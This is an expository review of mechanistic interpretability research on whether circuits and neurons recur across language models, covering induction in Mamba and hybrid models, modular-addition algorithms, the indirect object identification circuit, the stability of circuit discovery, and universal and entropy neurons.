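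Mamba can also learn a different implementation. In a further experiment, the distance between a key and its value varied, as it does in natural sentences, where other words may separate a person from what they ate. Mamba learned this task even without its convolutions, with a 93.4 per cent probability of the right answer in the largest models, although it had needed them to learn the original task. Restoring the key's identity at the value now repaired the answer, which means that Mamba had learned a two-layer form of induction much like a transformer's. The form a circuit takes therefore depends on the training task as well as the architecture.

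### How much depends on the short convolution

Mamba's short convolution lets it combine neighbouring tokens without a separate attention layer, roughly as Olsson's modified keys did for a one-layer transformer. In *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences*, Boesch and Wee (2026) measured the convolution's effect by switching it on and off in very small one-layer models. On lists of 32 pairs, it raised accuracy from 0.15 to 0.59 in a Mamba-2 model and from 0.52 to 0.98 in a Gated DeltaNet model. The paper is a preliminary preprint and has not been peer reviewed.

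Boesch and Wee also address an objection from Destiny Okpekpe and Antonio Orvieto, who argued in 2025 that Mamba can recover much of its recall without the convolution if researchers tune the learning rate. When Boesch and Wee tuned it, Gated DeltaNet without a convolution rose to 0.87, so the convolution mattered much less in that model than it had seemed. Mamba-2 without a convolution never got above 0.17. The convolution therefore seems important in practice for Mamba, but this evidence is small-scale and the dispute remains open.

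An architecture that can perform recall may not learn to do so in training. *State Space Models are Provably Comparable to Transformers in Dynamic Token Selection* (2024) proves that state-space models with feed-forward layers can solve associative recall with relatively few parameters. But in a harder task from Boesch and Wee, where a stretch of distracting tokens separated the pairs from the question, only one of ten training runs succeeded. When the researchers lengthened that stretch gradually during training, seven of ten succeeded. A mechanism that recurs under one training schedule may therefore be rare under another, even in the same architecture.

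### Retrieval in hybrid models

Many recent open-weight models are hybrids, usually with far fewer attention layers than fixed-state layers. Aviv Bick and colleagues had earlier traced retrieval in hybrids to a small number of attention heads.

Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026), in *Who Asks, Who Answers*, found a larger role for the non-attention layers. They studied the Qwen3.5 models, in which three of every four layers use Gated DeltaNet, and Granite 4.0, in which 36 of 40 layers use Mamba-2. Each prompt contained a dictionary of eight pairs and a question such as "What is the value of mango?" In the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model, one attention layer does the main lookup, and the three DeltaNet layers just before it build the query.

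To show this, the researchers took two prompts with the same dictionary but different questions. They copied the output of those three layers, at the last token only, from one prompt to the other. In 99 per cent of cases, the model then answered the question from the prompt they had copied from. Copying only the layers' internal state had the same effect just as often, while copying from any other block of DeltaNet layers did not have this effect. The state evidently carries the word being asked about forward to the point where attention uses it.

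Removing the same block, by contrast, left accuracy at 100 per cent. The main attention layer almost stopped attending to the right entry, but accuracy held because later attention layers recovered the answer. A researcher who only removed components could easily have missed the block's role. Compensating heads cause the same difficulty in transformers.

Zeng and colleagues also exchanged these blocks between the two families, using fitted linear maps to translate between their activation spaces. A block from the smallest Qwen model restored the accuracy of a 1-billion-parameter Granite model to 92 per cent, compared with 1 per cent without the block. The reverse exchange reached 95 per cent. A simple linear map in place of the block never exceeded 28 per cent, so the recovery depended on the transplanted block and not only on the linear maps. Networks with different recurrent layers and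 separate training had formed similar computations.

The result was weaker for larger models. A Qwen block worked well in the 7-billion-parameter Granite model, but the Granite blocks raised Qwen only to 46 per cent, compared with 35 per cent with no block and 75 per cent with its own. Granite uses two blocks for the job, with an attention layer between them, and the researchers suspect that this makes the job harder to transfer. The largest Qwen models also use several blocks, so no single block can redirect the answer.

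Hybrids may contain retrieval mechanisms that nobody has yet described. *Shifting Mechanisms* (2026) sorted models' predictions on retrieval tasks according to three known mechanisms. In two of the three hybrids it examined, RecurrentGemma and a small Granite model, nearly half of the predictions fitted none of these mechanisms. An unknown mechanism may explain this, but so may the models' small size.

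### Recognising induction without an attention pattern

The usual test for induction heads relies on attention weights, which Mamba lacks. Researchers can derive an implicit attention pattern from Mamba's internal matrices, as Ameen Ali and colleagues did in 2024, but the off-by-one delay would probably still make the test's results misleading. The test checks whether the later A attends to B, but in Mamba the pair A B enters the state at the token after B. A layer that performs induction could therefore score close to zero.

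Causal interventions worked better because they only require the researcher to replace an activation and observe the output, but they still needed adapting for Mamba. Arora and colleagues first intervened between layers, which suits a transformer, and their conclusion about Mamba changed when they looked inside the layer.

The induction algorithm probably recurs because there are few other ways to predict repeated text. A model must somehow link token A to the token B that followed it, then retrieve that link when A appears again. Networks trained on photographs have a similarly good reason to detect curves. It is therefore reasonable to expect induction in a new architecture that can support it. This reasoning is much less useful for predicting which component will perform induction, or whether tests developed on attention heads will detect it there.

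## Whether different models solve the same task with the same circuit

Many tasks can be solved in more ways than predicting repeated text can. Researchers can most easily see whether separate networks learn the same solution by studying a task so small that they can work out the possible solutions on paper and check which one each network has learned.

### Addition on a circle

Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock. Modulo 7, the numbers run from 0 to 6 and then start again, so 3 + 5 gives 1. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how small transformers add modulo 113.

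The network places each number at an angle on a circle. With seven numbers, 3 lies three sevenths of the way round and 5 lies five sevenths of the way round. The two angles add up to eight sevenths of a turn, which ends at the same place as one seventh, the position of 1. The network then scores every candidate answer *c*:

$$\text{score}(c) = \cos\left(\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{n}\right)$$

Here *a* and *b* are the inputs, *n* is the modulus and *k* is a frequency, set to 1 for now. A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when its angle is a whole number of turns, so for 3 + 5 modulo 7, cos(2π(3+5−*c*)/7) peaks at *c* = 1.

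The neighbouring answers 0 and 2 still score 0.62, which is uncomfortably close. Networks usually solve this by using several circles at once. On a circle with frequency 2, each step from one number to the next covers two sevenths of a turn, so different numbers become neighbours. The right answer scores 1 on every circle, while the wrong ones do well on some and badly on others:

| Candidate *c* | *k* = 1 | *k* = 2 | *k* = 3 | Sum |
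|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 0 or 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 3 or 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 4 or 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

Researchers call this a Fourier solution because it combines sines and cosines of different frequencies. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) reports that Nanda's transformers used three to eight of the 56 possible frequencies.

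### Clock, Pizza and group composition

Computing the cosine of a sum of two angles requires multiplication: cos(α+β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β. Nanda and his colleagues attributed this multiplication to the attention mechanism. Their version of the solution later became known as the Clock.

Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found a second version in 2023, the Pizza, which averages the two positions on the circle. The average of 3 and 5 points to four sevenths of a turn, half the angle of their sum, so later layers have to recover the full sum from it. The average also gets shorter as the two numbers approach opposite sides of the circle. Its length is |cos(π(*a*−*b*)/*n*)|, or 0.62 for 3 and 5 but only 0.22 for 0 and 3. The Clock doesn't have this weakness. The Pizza can compensate by using more frequencies, since 0 and 3 are close together on the circle with frequency 2.

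Zhong's team found that which version a network learns depends partly on how freely its attention weights can change with the input. A head that must always attend equally to both numbers can only average them, which leads to the Pizza version. The team also found both versions inside a single network.

Chughtai and colleagues extended the Clock to groups in general. The network first multiplies the matrices for elements *a* and *b*. To score each candidate *c*, it multiplies that product by the matrix for the inverse of *c* and sums the diagonal of the result. This sum is largest when *c* is correct, because the matrices then cancel to the identity. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations, and the sum is twice the cosine above.

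The researchers tested this most thoroughly on the 120 ways of reordering five objects. One network used only two of the available sets of matrices, the sign and standard representations. These two accounted for 84.8 per cent of the variation in the network's scores for all 120 answers. When the researchers kept only this part of the scores, test loss fell by 70 per cent, so the remainder was mostly noise. When they deleted the product of the standard representation's matrices from the activations, loss rose from about two millionths to 7.55, which is worse than random guessing.

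The choice of matrices varied between seeds, but the sets called "sign" and "standard" were the most common across 50 runs of the same network. The researchers had expected networks to prefer simpler sets, but found only a loose tendency to do so. Networks learned one alternative less often than the standard set, even though it has the same size and would perform better for a given total weight. Transformers consistently used fewer sets than plain feed-forward networks, despite having more parameters.

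### Rival explanations and a common abstraction

Dashiell Stander and colleagues trained networks on reorderings under the same conditions and reached a different explanation, based on cosets. The numbers modulo 6 divide into the cosets {0, 3}, {1, 4} and {2, 5}, whose members differ by a multiple of 3. If a neuron fires only when the answer is in {1, 4}, its firing rules out four of the six possible answers, and a few such neurons can together identify the answer. For reorderings, an example of a coset is the set of all reorderings that move a given object to a given place.

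McCracken and colleagues describe this work as refuting Chughtai's claim of a universal algorithm. If they are right, the case for even weak universality is weaker, because it rested on every network using the same algorithm. The deletion experiments don't show whether the networks use matrix multiplication or a coset computation. The entries of the standard matrices also determine which object goes to which place, so deleting them would destroy both computations.

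McCracken and his co-authors argue that all these accounts describe versions of one abstract algorithm. Because 7 is prime, the numbers modulo 7 do not divide into equal cosets. But a neuron tuned to the answer 1 on the circle with frequency 1 has a positive score only for 0, 1 and 2, and one tuned to 1 on the circle with frequency 2 has a positive score only for 1, 4 and 5. Only 1 is in both of these sets, which the researchers call approximate cosets. They call the overall method the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem, after the theorem that identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13.

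They also prove how few frequencies this requires. If a network picks *m* frequencies at random, the right answer beats every wrong one by more than δ*m* with a probability of at least ρ, provided that

$$m > \frac{2\ln n - 2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta) - 1}$$

With *n* = 113, six frequencies are enough for the top score to lead by a tenth of its value with 90 per cent probability, which is in line with the three to eight frequencies that Nanda found. In feed-forward networks and both kinds of transformer, the number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of *n*, as the theorem suggests. The exception is a network with one hidden layer and no trainable input vectors, which learns all of the roughly *n*/2 frequencies.

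So whether these networks share a solution depends on how much detail the description includes:

| Description | Do networks agree? |
|---|---|
| Intersect approximate cosets | Yes, in the networks that McCracken and colleagues tested |
| Clock or Pizza | Depends on the attention design, and one network can contain both |
| Which frequencies or matrices | Varies between seeds |

The models agree at the top of this table partly because the description there leaves out details. That description still predicts when neurons fire and how many frequencies a network needs, but a researcher who wants to edit a particular network also has to know which frequencies it uses. McCracken and colleagues tested the theory only on modular addition, and its extension to other groups is still a conjecture.

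### Indirect object identification

Researchers usually start from a circuit found in one model and look for it in others, because nobody can list all the ways a language model might solve a task in ordinary English. The most familiar of these circuits comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter model. The task was indirect object identification (IOI), in which the model has to supply the next word after text such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The answer is Mary, the name that appears only once.

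The circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads and works roughly like this:

1. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and record its position. Induction heads supply the same information by attending to the token after the first "John".
2. At the end of the prompt, S-inhibition heads read this record and steer later heads away from John, the subject.
3. Name-mover heads attend to Mary instead and raise the score of "Mary" as the next word.

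The circuit kept 87 per cent of the gap between the two names' scores when the researchers disabled every other head. But when they disabled all the name-mover heads in the full model, the gap shrank by only 5 per cent, because backup heads that had done little copying before took over the copying.

Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, looked for the same types of head in three models with about a billion active parameters. Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B are ordinary transformers trained on different data. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, with training data and a general layout similar to OLMo's. Xu selected heads by their attention patterns, replaced their outputs with averages and measured how often the right name was still the model's top prediction. For two of the head types, Xu repeated this with ten random sets of heads from the same layers. The table gives the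 change in percentage points, with the average for the random sets in brackets:

| | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before removal | 90.4% | 87.8% | 58.6% |
| Previous-token heads | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Induction heads | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Name-mover heads | +7 (+2.7) | −17 (−9.6) | −18 (−0.5) |
| S-inhibition heads | −33 (−4.4) | −32 (−6.6) | +1 (−10.6) |

A different type of head matters most in each model. In Pythia, it is the previous-token heads. Removing them hurt performance on this task but had no effect on a task about comparing years, so the damage was not a general breakdown. One of Pythia's name-mover heads attends about 20 times more strongly to the right name than to the subject, yet removing it along with the next four made the model slightly more accurate. An attention pattern that fits a role is therefore weak evidence that the head performs it.

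The models have more in common than the table shows. Removing the S-inhibition heads from OLMoE barely changed its top prediction, but the gap between the two names' scores fell from 3.95 to 0.95. These heads therefore contribute in all three models. In Pythia, removing the name-mover and S-inhibition heads together cut accuracy to 37.6 per cent and made the model favour the subject, although removing the name-movers alone had not hurt performance.

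That result recalls the backup heads in GPT-2 small. Xu treats name-movers as the main cause of the behaviour there, but a test that removes them would probably have made them look unimportant in that model too. The original researchers identified them by path patching, which measures a head's direct effect on the output before other heads can compensate. This change of method may explain some of the apparent difference between GPT-2 small and Pythia.

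Xu also tested the models on comparing years, continuing sequences such as days of the week, and remembering which person lives in which city. On the city task, OLMo and OLMoE both depended most on previous-token heads, and removing these heads lowered their scores by 32 and 38 points. Xu's conclusion that no two of the twelve combinations of task and model have the same main type of head with a similar effect therefore seems too strong. Previous-token heads also mattered most in OLMoE for years and sequences. Xu suggests that mixture-of-experts models may generally rely on them, but the evidence so far comes from only one such model.

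Each of the three models also comes from a single training run, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of architecture from those of data or chance. Simpler circuits may be more stable. A companion paper, *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026), reports that every model tested needed a small induction circuit of three to six heads, although the heads differed across six seeds of a small model. The search procedure carried over to each of these models, but the detailed IOI finding from GPT-2 small did not. The procedure looks only for types of head that researchers already know, so it can miss others.

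### Conflicting results for GPT-2 small

Xu also states that GPT-2 with 124 million parameters cannot do IOI. In Xu's results, the model predicted the right name on 13 per cent of prompts and ranked it above the subject's name on 57 per cent, which is little better than chance. *Interpretability in the Wild* reports that the same model ranked the right name above the subject's on 99.3 per cent of 100,000 examples.

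The prompts do not explain such a large gap. Xu's template is almost identical to the standard example, and the Pythia and OLMo models did well on it. The original study used 15 templates and Xu used one, and wording can matter a great deal. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, found that GPT-2 small failed on 93.3 per cent of prompts in which someone gave "the keys", compared with 7.5 per cent for seven other objects. But the model's overall accuracy was still 79.7 per cent. They required the model to produce the right name, as Xu did, so the stricter measure can't explain the 13 per cent either.

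The "GPT-2 124M" in Xu's comparison may be a new model with the same architecture as OpenAI's GPT-2, because *Spectral Probe-Circuits* lists FineWeb among its training datasets, and FineWeb appeared years after OpenAI released GPT-2. This is only a guess, but two studies of OpenAI's model found that it usually solves the task, and their results are a better guide to its performance than Xu's. Xu's comparison of the three larger models does not depend on which GPT-2 was used.

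### Consistency within model families

Circuits seem to be more similar within a family of models than between families. *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality* (2026) examined how transformers with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters compare two numbers. Qwen models of different sizes had highly consistent circuits, in which a few attention heads write the relevant signal. In other families, the information appeared much earlier in the network and was spread over many components. Models in one family usually share much of their training data and many design decisions, so their agreement is weaker evidence for universality than agreement between unrelated models.

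Circuits in the Pythia family are similarly consistent. Curt Tigges and colleagues (2024) followed several circuits through the training of Pythia models of different sizes. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) summarises their results as showing that the circuits developed along similar lines at each size. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same work found consistent IOI circuits across Pythia sizes.

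Unrelated models can still share more general patterns. Wilam (2026), in *What, Where, and How*, compared two code-writing models, one from Qwen and one from DeepSeek, on 58 concepts from Python and 57 from Rust. For each concept, such as a loop, Wilam found the neurons that fired on every prompt containing it, then measured what share of them did not fire when the concept's keyword appeared in a comment or a name. The concepts ranked similarly by this share in both models, with correlations of 0.64 for Python and 0.67 for Rust. But the share peaked around layers 17 to 19 in the Qwen model and in layers 6 and 7 in the DeepSeek model, so someone who used one model to choose which layers to examine in the other would have chosen the wrong ones.

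### Five ways in which circuits can correspond

Results like these are hard to compare because researchers mean different things by "the same circuit". Trott proposes five kinds of correspondence that a claim might refer to:

- Functional: components in both models do the same job, wherever they are.
- Positional: they are in the same layer, or at a similar relative depth.
- Developmental: they form at a similar point in training.
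- Relational: they connect to other components in the same way, as when an induction head depends on a previous-token head.
- Configurational: they correspond to similar regions or shapes in the space of weights or activations.

Under this scheme, induction heads correspond in the first four ways. Trott suggests looking for other candidates among operations that deal directly with tokens and clearly help predict the next one, rather than starting from abstract human concepts.

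He tested the scheme on 1-back heads, another name for previous-token heads. For a sentence of *n* tokens, a head's score is its average attention to the previous token:

$$R_h = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n} A_h(i,\, i-1)$$

Here *A<sub>h</sub>*(*i*, *i*−1) is head *h*'s attention from token *i* to the token before it. Trott measured this on ten English stories, using nine seeds of each of four Pythia sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, at 16 points in training. In every model, the highest head score began to rise at around 1,000 training steps, or about two billion tokens. A single curve fitted to all the models explained 95 per cent of the variation. Larger models developed these heads somewhat earlier and faster, and reached higher maximum scores. The heads' positions varied considerably more, especially between sizes.

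These models shared their training data and came from one family, so one would expect strong agreement. Trott also measured only attention, which he acknowledges is not enough to establish what a head does. Xu found previous-token heads in all three of the larger models, but removing them ruined performance on IOI in Pythia and improved accuracy in OLMoE. So a head can recur with the same attention pattern while the computations that depend on it change.

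### Circuits that vary within one model

All comparisons between models assume that researchers can find a stable circuit in each one. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested this assumption within single models. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing details such as the number of people in an IOI sentence or the grammatical form. They then used an automated method to find a circuit for each variant in GPT-2 small and in two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, testing each model only on tasks it could handle.

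An automated method treats the model as a network of components joined by edges, where an edge means that one component takes another's output as input. The method estimates how much each edge contributes to the answer. The researchers kept the top 5 per cent of edges as the circuit, disabled everything else, and tested each circuit on another variant of the same task. Of 136 pairs of variants, both circuits worked on the other variant in 43 pairs, only one did in 86, and neither did in 7.

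IOI did particularly badly, with only 3 of its 21 pairs working in both directions and none of those in GPT-2 small. This makes it doubtful that there is a single IOI circuit even in GPT-2 small, where researchers first described one. By contrast, all nine pairs for completing a repeated sequence, the kind of task that induction heads solve, worked in both directions. That task has only three variants, but the result fits the other evidence that induction is unusually stable.

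A circuit can also score well while combining several mechanisms, so a high score does not prove that it represents only one. On a mixture of arithmetic and a task that tracks which object is in which box, the method returned one circuit that preserved 92 per cent of the model's performance on arithmetic and 70 per cent on boxes. A circuit found on arithmetic alone failed completely on boxes, and one found on boxes alone preserved only 12 per cent of the performance on arithmetic.

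Bayat Makou and colleagues found the opposite problem, in which circuits look different but do the same thing. In their copying task, a model sees a sequence such as A B C D and has to predict D when A B C appears again. They kept the task fixed but drew the tokens from common or rare parts of the vocabulary. They extracted 75 circuits across five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, including three circuits for each condition in each model.

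Circuits for common and rare tokens had different edges, but repeated extractions from tokens of similar frequency also differed from each other. Edges found only with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In every model above 70 million parameters, a core of edges shared by most conditions recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. The researchers conclude that the method picks one of many roughly equivalent sets of edges, because a network often has several routes for the same information.

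The negative result would mean little if the tests could not detect a real difference. To check that they could, the researchers trained small transformers to follow two different rules depending on a cue, and confirmed separately that the rules used different components. The same tests found a difference. The tests could still have missed small effects in the Pythia models, or differences within individual components.

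The two studies are compatible, since Rai, Geva and Yao also found that circuits carried over on tasks like copying, and their failures came mainly from IOI and the task about boxes. Both studies also show that counting shared edges is a poor way to compare mechanisms. In Rai, Geva and Yao's study, the typical overlap on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.45 for pairs that worked in neither direction and 0.54 for pairs that worked in both. A difference between two models' edge lists may therefore be only an arbitrary result of the discovery method.

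Claims that two models use similar circuits can also be unreliable, because many studies test a circuit by keeping all the outgoing connections of its components, including ones the circuit-finding method did not select. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this can raise a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections. Two circuits could therefore both pass the looser test because of connections that were not identified as part of either.

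To show that two models use different circuits, researchers would need to find that the circuits differ more between the models than they do within each model when the extraction is repeated or the prompts are reworded. Xu's comparison is less affected by arbitrary edges because it removes groups of heads instead of comparing edge lists. But its IOI result comes from a single prompt template, and IOI is the task where rewording has caused the most problems.

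The best of these checks is also much harder to carry out between models. Within one model, a researcher can take a circuit found on one set of prompts and run it on another. But heads in separately trained models have no natural one-to-one correspondence, so a list of edges from Pythia does not identify a circuit in OLMo. The closest equivalent is the kind of transplant that Zeng and colleagues performed between hybrid models, using fitted maps to translate between them.

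## Neurons that match across training runs

Like attention heads, neurons in separately trained models do not correspond one to one. But a researcher can run two models on the same inputs, record when each neuron fires, and look for pairs that fire in the same places. Li and colleagues did this for image classifiers. Gurnee and colleagues later did it for language models that differed only in seed, and estimated that 1 to 5 per cent of neurons recur.

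### How the researchers scored a neuron

The main experiment used five versions of GPT-2 medium, called a to e. Each has 24 layers of 4,096 neurons, or 98,304 neurons in total. To score neuron *i* in model a, the researchers did the following:

1. They ran the models on the same 100 million tokens from the Pile, a large public collection of text.
2. They correlated neuron *i* with every neuron in model b, in any layer, and kept only the highest correlation.
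3. They replaced the neurons in each layer of model b with random mixtures of those neurons, and again kept the highest correlation with neuron *i*. This is the baseline.
4. They subtracted the baseline from the first figure.
5. They repeated this for models c, d and e, and averaged the four results.

The correlation is the ordinary Pearson correlation, which is 1 if two neurons rise and fall exactly together and 0 if their activations have no linear relationship:

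$$\rho_{i,j} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(v_i-\mu_i)(v_j-\mu_j)\big]}{\sigma_i\,\sigma_j}$$

Here *v* is a neuron's activation, μ its mean and σ its standard deviation over all the tokens. The final score is called the excess correlation:

$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{m\in M}\Big(\max_{j}\rho_{i,j}^{a,m} - \max_{j}\bar\rho_{i,j}^{a,m}\Big)$$

*M* is the set of comparison models (b to e), and the bar marks correlations with the random mixtures.

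The mixtures come from multiplying a layer's activations by a random matrix, which roughly rotates the activation space. The rotated layer holds the same information, but its axes are arbitrary directions instead of neurons. With so many candidates, the best match will correlate somewhat with almost anything. If neurons were no more special than other directions, they would match no better than the mixtures, and the excess correlation would be close to zero.

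Suppose an invented neuron in model a has these results:

| Model | Best neuron | Best random mixture | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| b | 0.82 | 0.22 | 0.60 |
| c | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.58 |
| d | 0.85 | 0.24 | 0.61 |
| e | 0.75 | 0.18 | 0.57 |

Its excess correlation is the average of the last column, 0.59. Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5, so this one qualifies. With baselines of about 0.2, a neuron needs an ordinary correlation of about 0.7 to qualify, so the test is stricter than that of Li and colleagues, who applied a cut-off of 0.5 to the ordinary correlation.

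### How many neurons matched

In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons (1.27 per cent) passed, although the paper gives the share as 1.23 per cent. The share was 1.26 per cent in Pythia-160M and 4.16 per cent in GPT-2 small.

Gurnee and colleagues suggest that larger models may have a smaller share of universal neurons, which would explain why GPT-2 small scored higher than GPT-2 medium. But Pythia-160M has as many neurons as GPT-2 small, in the same number of layers, so size can't be the whole explanation. Pythia-160M and GPT-2 small differ in their training text, in how they represent position and in whether training randomly switched off some activations. GPT-2 medium matches GPT-2 small in all three, so none of these can be the whole explanation either.

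The threshold of 0.5 is a convention, and the researchers acknowledge that no principled threshold exists. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, measured how much the choice matters in the same kind of GPT-2 small models. At 300,000 steps, partway through training, 11.3 per cent of neurons passed a threshold of 0.4, 5.7 per cent passed 0.5 and 2.4 per cent passed 0.6. They scored each pair of models separately and used only 5 million tokens, so their 5.7 per cent is not directly comparable with the 4.16 per cent above. Changing the threshold by 0.1 roughly doubled or halved the count, so any single percentage depends heavily on the threshold chosen.

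Two other results are less sensitive to the threshold. A neuron with a close counterpart in one model usually has one in the others. In GPT-2 medium, the similarity between a neuron and its best match was on average only 0.05 higher in the model with the closest match than in the model with the weakest. Matched neurons also tend to sit at similar depths, which suggests that different networks do similar kinds of work at similar stages, even when most of their individual neurons differ.

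### What the matched neurons respond to

Universal neurons are unusual even when examined within a single model. They are inactive on most tokens but occasionally fire very strongly, as expected of a neuron that detects a single, fairly rare property. They also have large weights, which training penalises, so they probably improve the model's predictions enough to outweigh the penalty.

To sort them into families, Gurnee and colleagues inspected many by hand and then wrote several hundred automatic tests. Each test labels every token according to whether it has some property, such as containing a digit, and measures how much of the variation in the neuron's activation the label explains:

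$$1-\frac{(1-p)\,\sigma^2(v\mid y=0)+p\,\sigma^2(v\mid y=1)}{\sigma^2(v)}$$

Here *y* is the label, *p* is the proportion of tokens with the property and σ² is the variance. The result is near 1 if the property almost determines the activation, and near 0 if it tells us nothing. The main families were:

- Unigram neurons fire on one particular word or part of a word. They are the most common family and mostly occur in the first two layers. Some respond to a single letter and, more weakly, to tokens that begin with it. Universal neurons of this kind exist for 18 of the 26 letters.
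- Previous-token neurons depend on the token before the current one, for example on whether it contained a comma.
- Position neurons respond to how far into the text a token stands, whatever the token is.
- Syntax neurons respond to grammatical properties such as negation, plurals and verb forms.
- Context neurons respond to a topic or type of text, such as medical abstracts, places in Canada or text that is not in English.

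Previous-token neurons give a model information that previous-token heads also carry, so removing only the neurons or only the heads may make the removed part seem less important than it is.

Many universal neurons also have near duplicates within the same model. For example, 105 of them respond to the marker at the beginning of a text. The 1,253 matched neurons therefore represent fewer than 1,253 separate features. Because few of the duplicates have nearly identical weights, some may respond alike to a common feature but differently to rarer ones. Matched neurons in two different models could differ in the same way.

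### What some of them do

A neuron's activations show what it responds to, but not what it causes, so Gurnee and colleagues also studied neurons by their output weights. In later layers, nearly all the universal neurons raise or lower the scores of a recognisable group of tokens, such as years. Neurons that raise scores become more common from about halfway through the network, but at the very end neurons that lower scores outnumber them. This pattern appeared in all five GPT-2 medium models and in five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Such a pattern can recur even if no neuron in one model matches a neuron in another.

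One neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 medium has large weights but hardly any direct effect on the score of any token. It acts through normalisation, the step that rescales the residual stream before the model converts it into scores. The neuron adds a large amount in a direction that barely contributes to the scores. This makes the vector longer, so normalisation shrinks everything else in it, and the scores move closer together. If there were only two tokens, with scores of 4 and 2, the first would have a probability of 88 per cent. Halving both scores would lower this to 73 per cent without changing which token is more likely.

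The researchers tested this by fixing the neuron's activation at various values and comparing the effects with those of 20 random neurons. Higher values made the predictions much less certain but mostly left the ranking unchanged. They called it an entropy neuron, after the standard measure of uncertainty. However, forcing a neuron's activation may not show how the model normally uses the neuron. In some cases, raising the activation also made the model more certain.

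Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, addressed the first problem. They replaced each neuron's natural activation with its average, once while letting the normalisation adjust and once while holding its scale fixed. Fixing the scale made no significant difference for 100 random neurons in GPT-2 small, but it made a large difference for six entropy neurons, some of which lost most of their effect. They also found about a dozen directions, out of 768, that the conversion to scores almost eliminates, and the entropy neurons write almost entirely into these.

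They also found entropy neurons in Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B. These models come from different developers, so this is stronger evidence of recurrence than a match between seeds, and the researchers identified the neurons by their mechanism instead of by correlating activations. A common method that estimates a neuron's importance from its direct effect on the scores would have missed entropy neurons in all of these models.

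Other neurons can switch off attention heads. A head's attention weights must add up to one, and many heads put nearly all of their attention on the marker at the beginning of the text when their output would not be useful. In GPT-2 medium, what the typical head copies from this marker is about 19 times smaller than what it copies from other tokens. A neuron that increases a head's attention to the marker therefore reduces the head's output. When Gurnee and colleagues removed one such neuron's contribution to the input of a head in the next layer, the head attended less to the marker and its output grew. They show five more examples, but all six come from one model.

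Nandan and colleagues tried to measure how important universal neurons are as a group. They report that setting all of these neurons to zero changed the model's predictions substantially, while setting all the others to zero changed them very little. Taken literally, this would mean that GPT-2 small hardly needs about 94 per cent of its neurons, which is difficult to believe and which the paper does not explain. The damage was also far greater in the first layer than in any other, so the result may reflect that layer's importance more than the neurons' universality.

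### Larger models and different families

Nobody has published the same experiment on a large model, because it would require training the model several times. Dravid and colleagues instead compared existing models from four families (Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen2.5), ranging from about 100 million to 30 billion parameters. Because the families split text into tokens differently, the researchers averaged activations over stretches of text whose boundaries both tokenizers shared.

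As in their vision experiments, the number of matched neurons grew more slowly than the total, with exponents between about 0.5 and 0.7. The total rises about fiftyfold across this range, from 40,000 to 2 million. At those exponents, the number of matches would grow by a factor of 7 to 15, so the share of neurons that match would fall to between 14 and 31 per cent of its starting value. That fits Gurnee's suggestion about size, but the two studies' counts are not directly comparable, because Dravid's matching rule sets no minimum correlation. When the researchers scrambled the text positions in one model, only about 20 to 100 matches remained, so chance explains few of the original matches.

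In larger Pythia models, the matched neurons responded more often to code and mathematics, even though every Pythia model was trained on the same mixture of text. One neuron in the 6.9-billion-parameter model responds to JavaScript. The researchers used it to pick JavaScript functions out of a collection in six programming languages, and it scored 0.98 on a scale where 1 means perfect selection. An unmatched neuron that also responds to JavaScript scored 0.09, barely above the random-selection score of 0.06. The comparison covers one hand-picked pair of neurons, but it supports using recurrence to find interpretable parts of a model without first deciding what to look for.

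### Why so few neurons match

Almost all neurons fail the matching test even when the models differ only in random seed. Changing the architecture seems to reduce matches further, since Wang and colleagues found almost no matching neurons between Pythia and Mamba.

Superposition is part of the explanation, because two networks may mix their features across neurons in different ways. Even without superposition, there is only limited pressure for features to line up with neurons. The non-linear function acts on each neuron separately, which gives neurons some advantage over other directions, and universal neurons do match more closely than the rotated baseline. But training optimizes for good predictions, and a later layer can use a feature from a combination of neurons as easily as from one.

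The low share of matched neurons in GPT-2 doesn't show that few of its features recur, because two layers can represent the same features without any of their neurons matching. For example, one layer might give each of 16 independent, equally strong features its own neuron, while another spreads each feature evenly over all 16 of its neurons. Every neuron in the first layer would then have a correlation of only 1/√16, or 0.25, with any neuron in the second, ignoring signs. None would pass the test, although the right weighted sum of neurons in the second layer would recover each feature exactly. Gurnee and colleagues recognise this limitation and suggest repeating the experiment with a learned dictionary of features in place of neurons.

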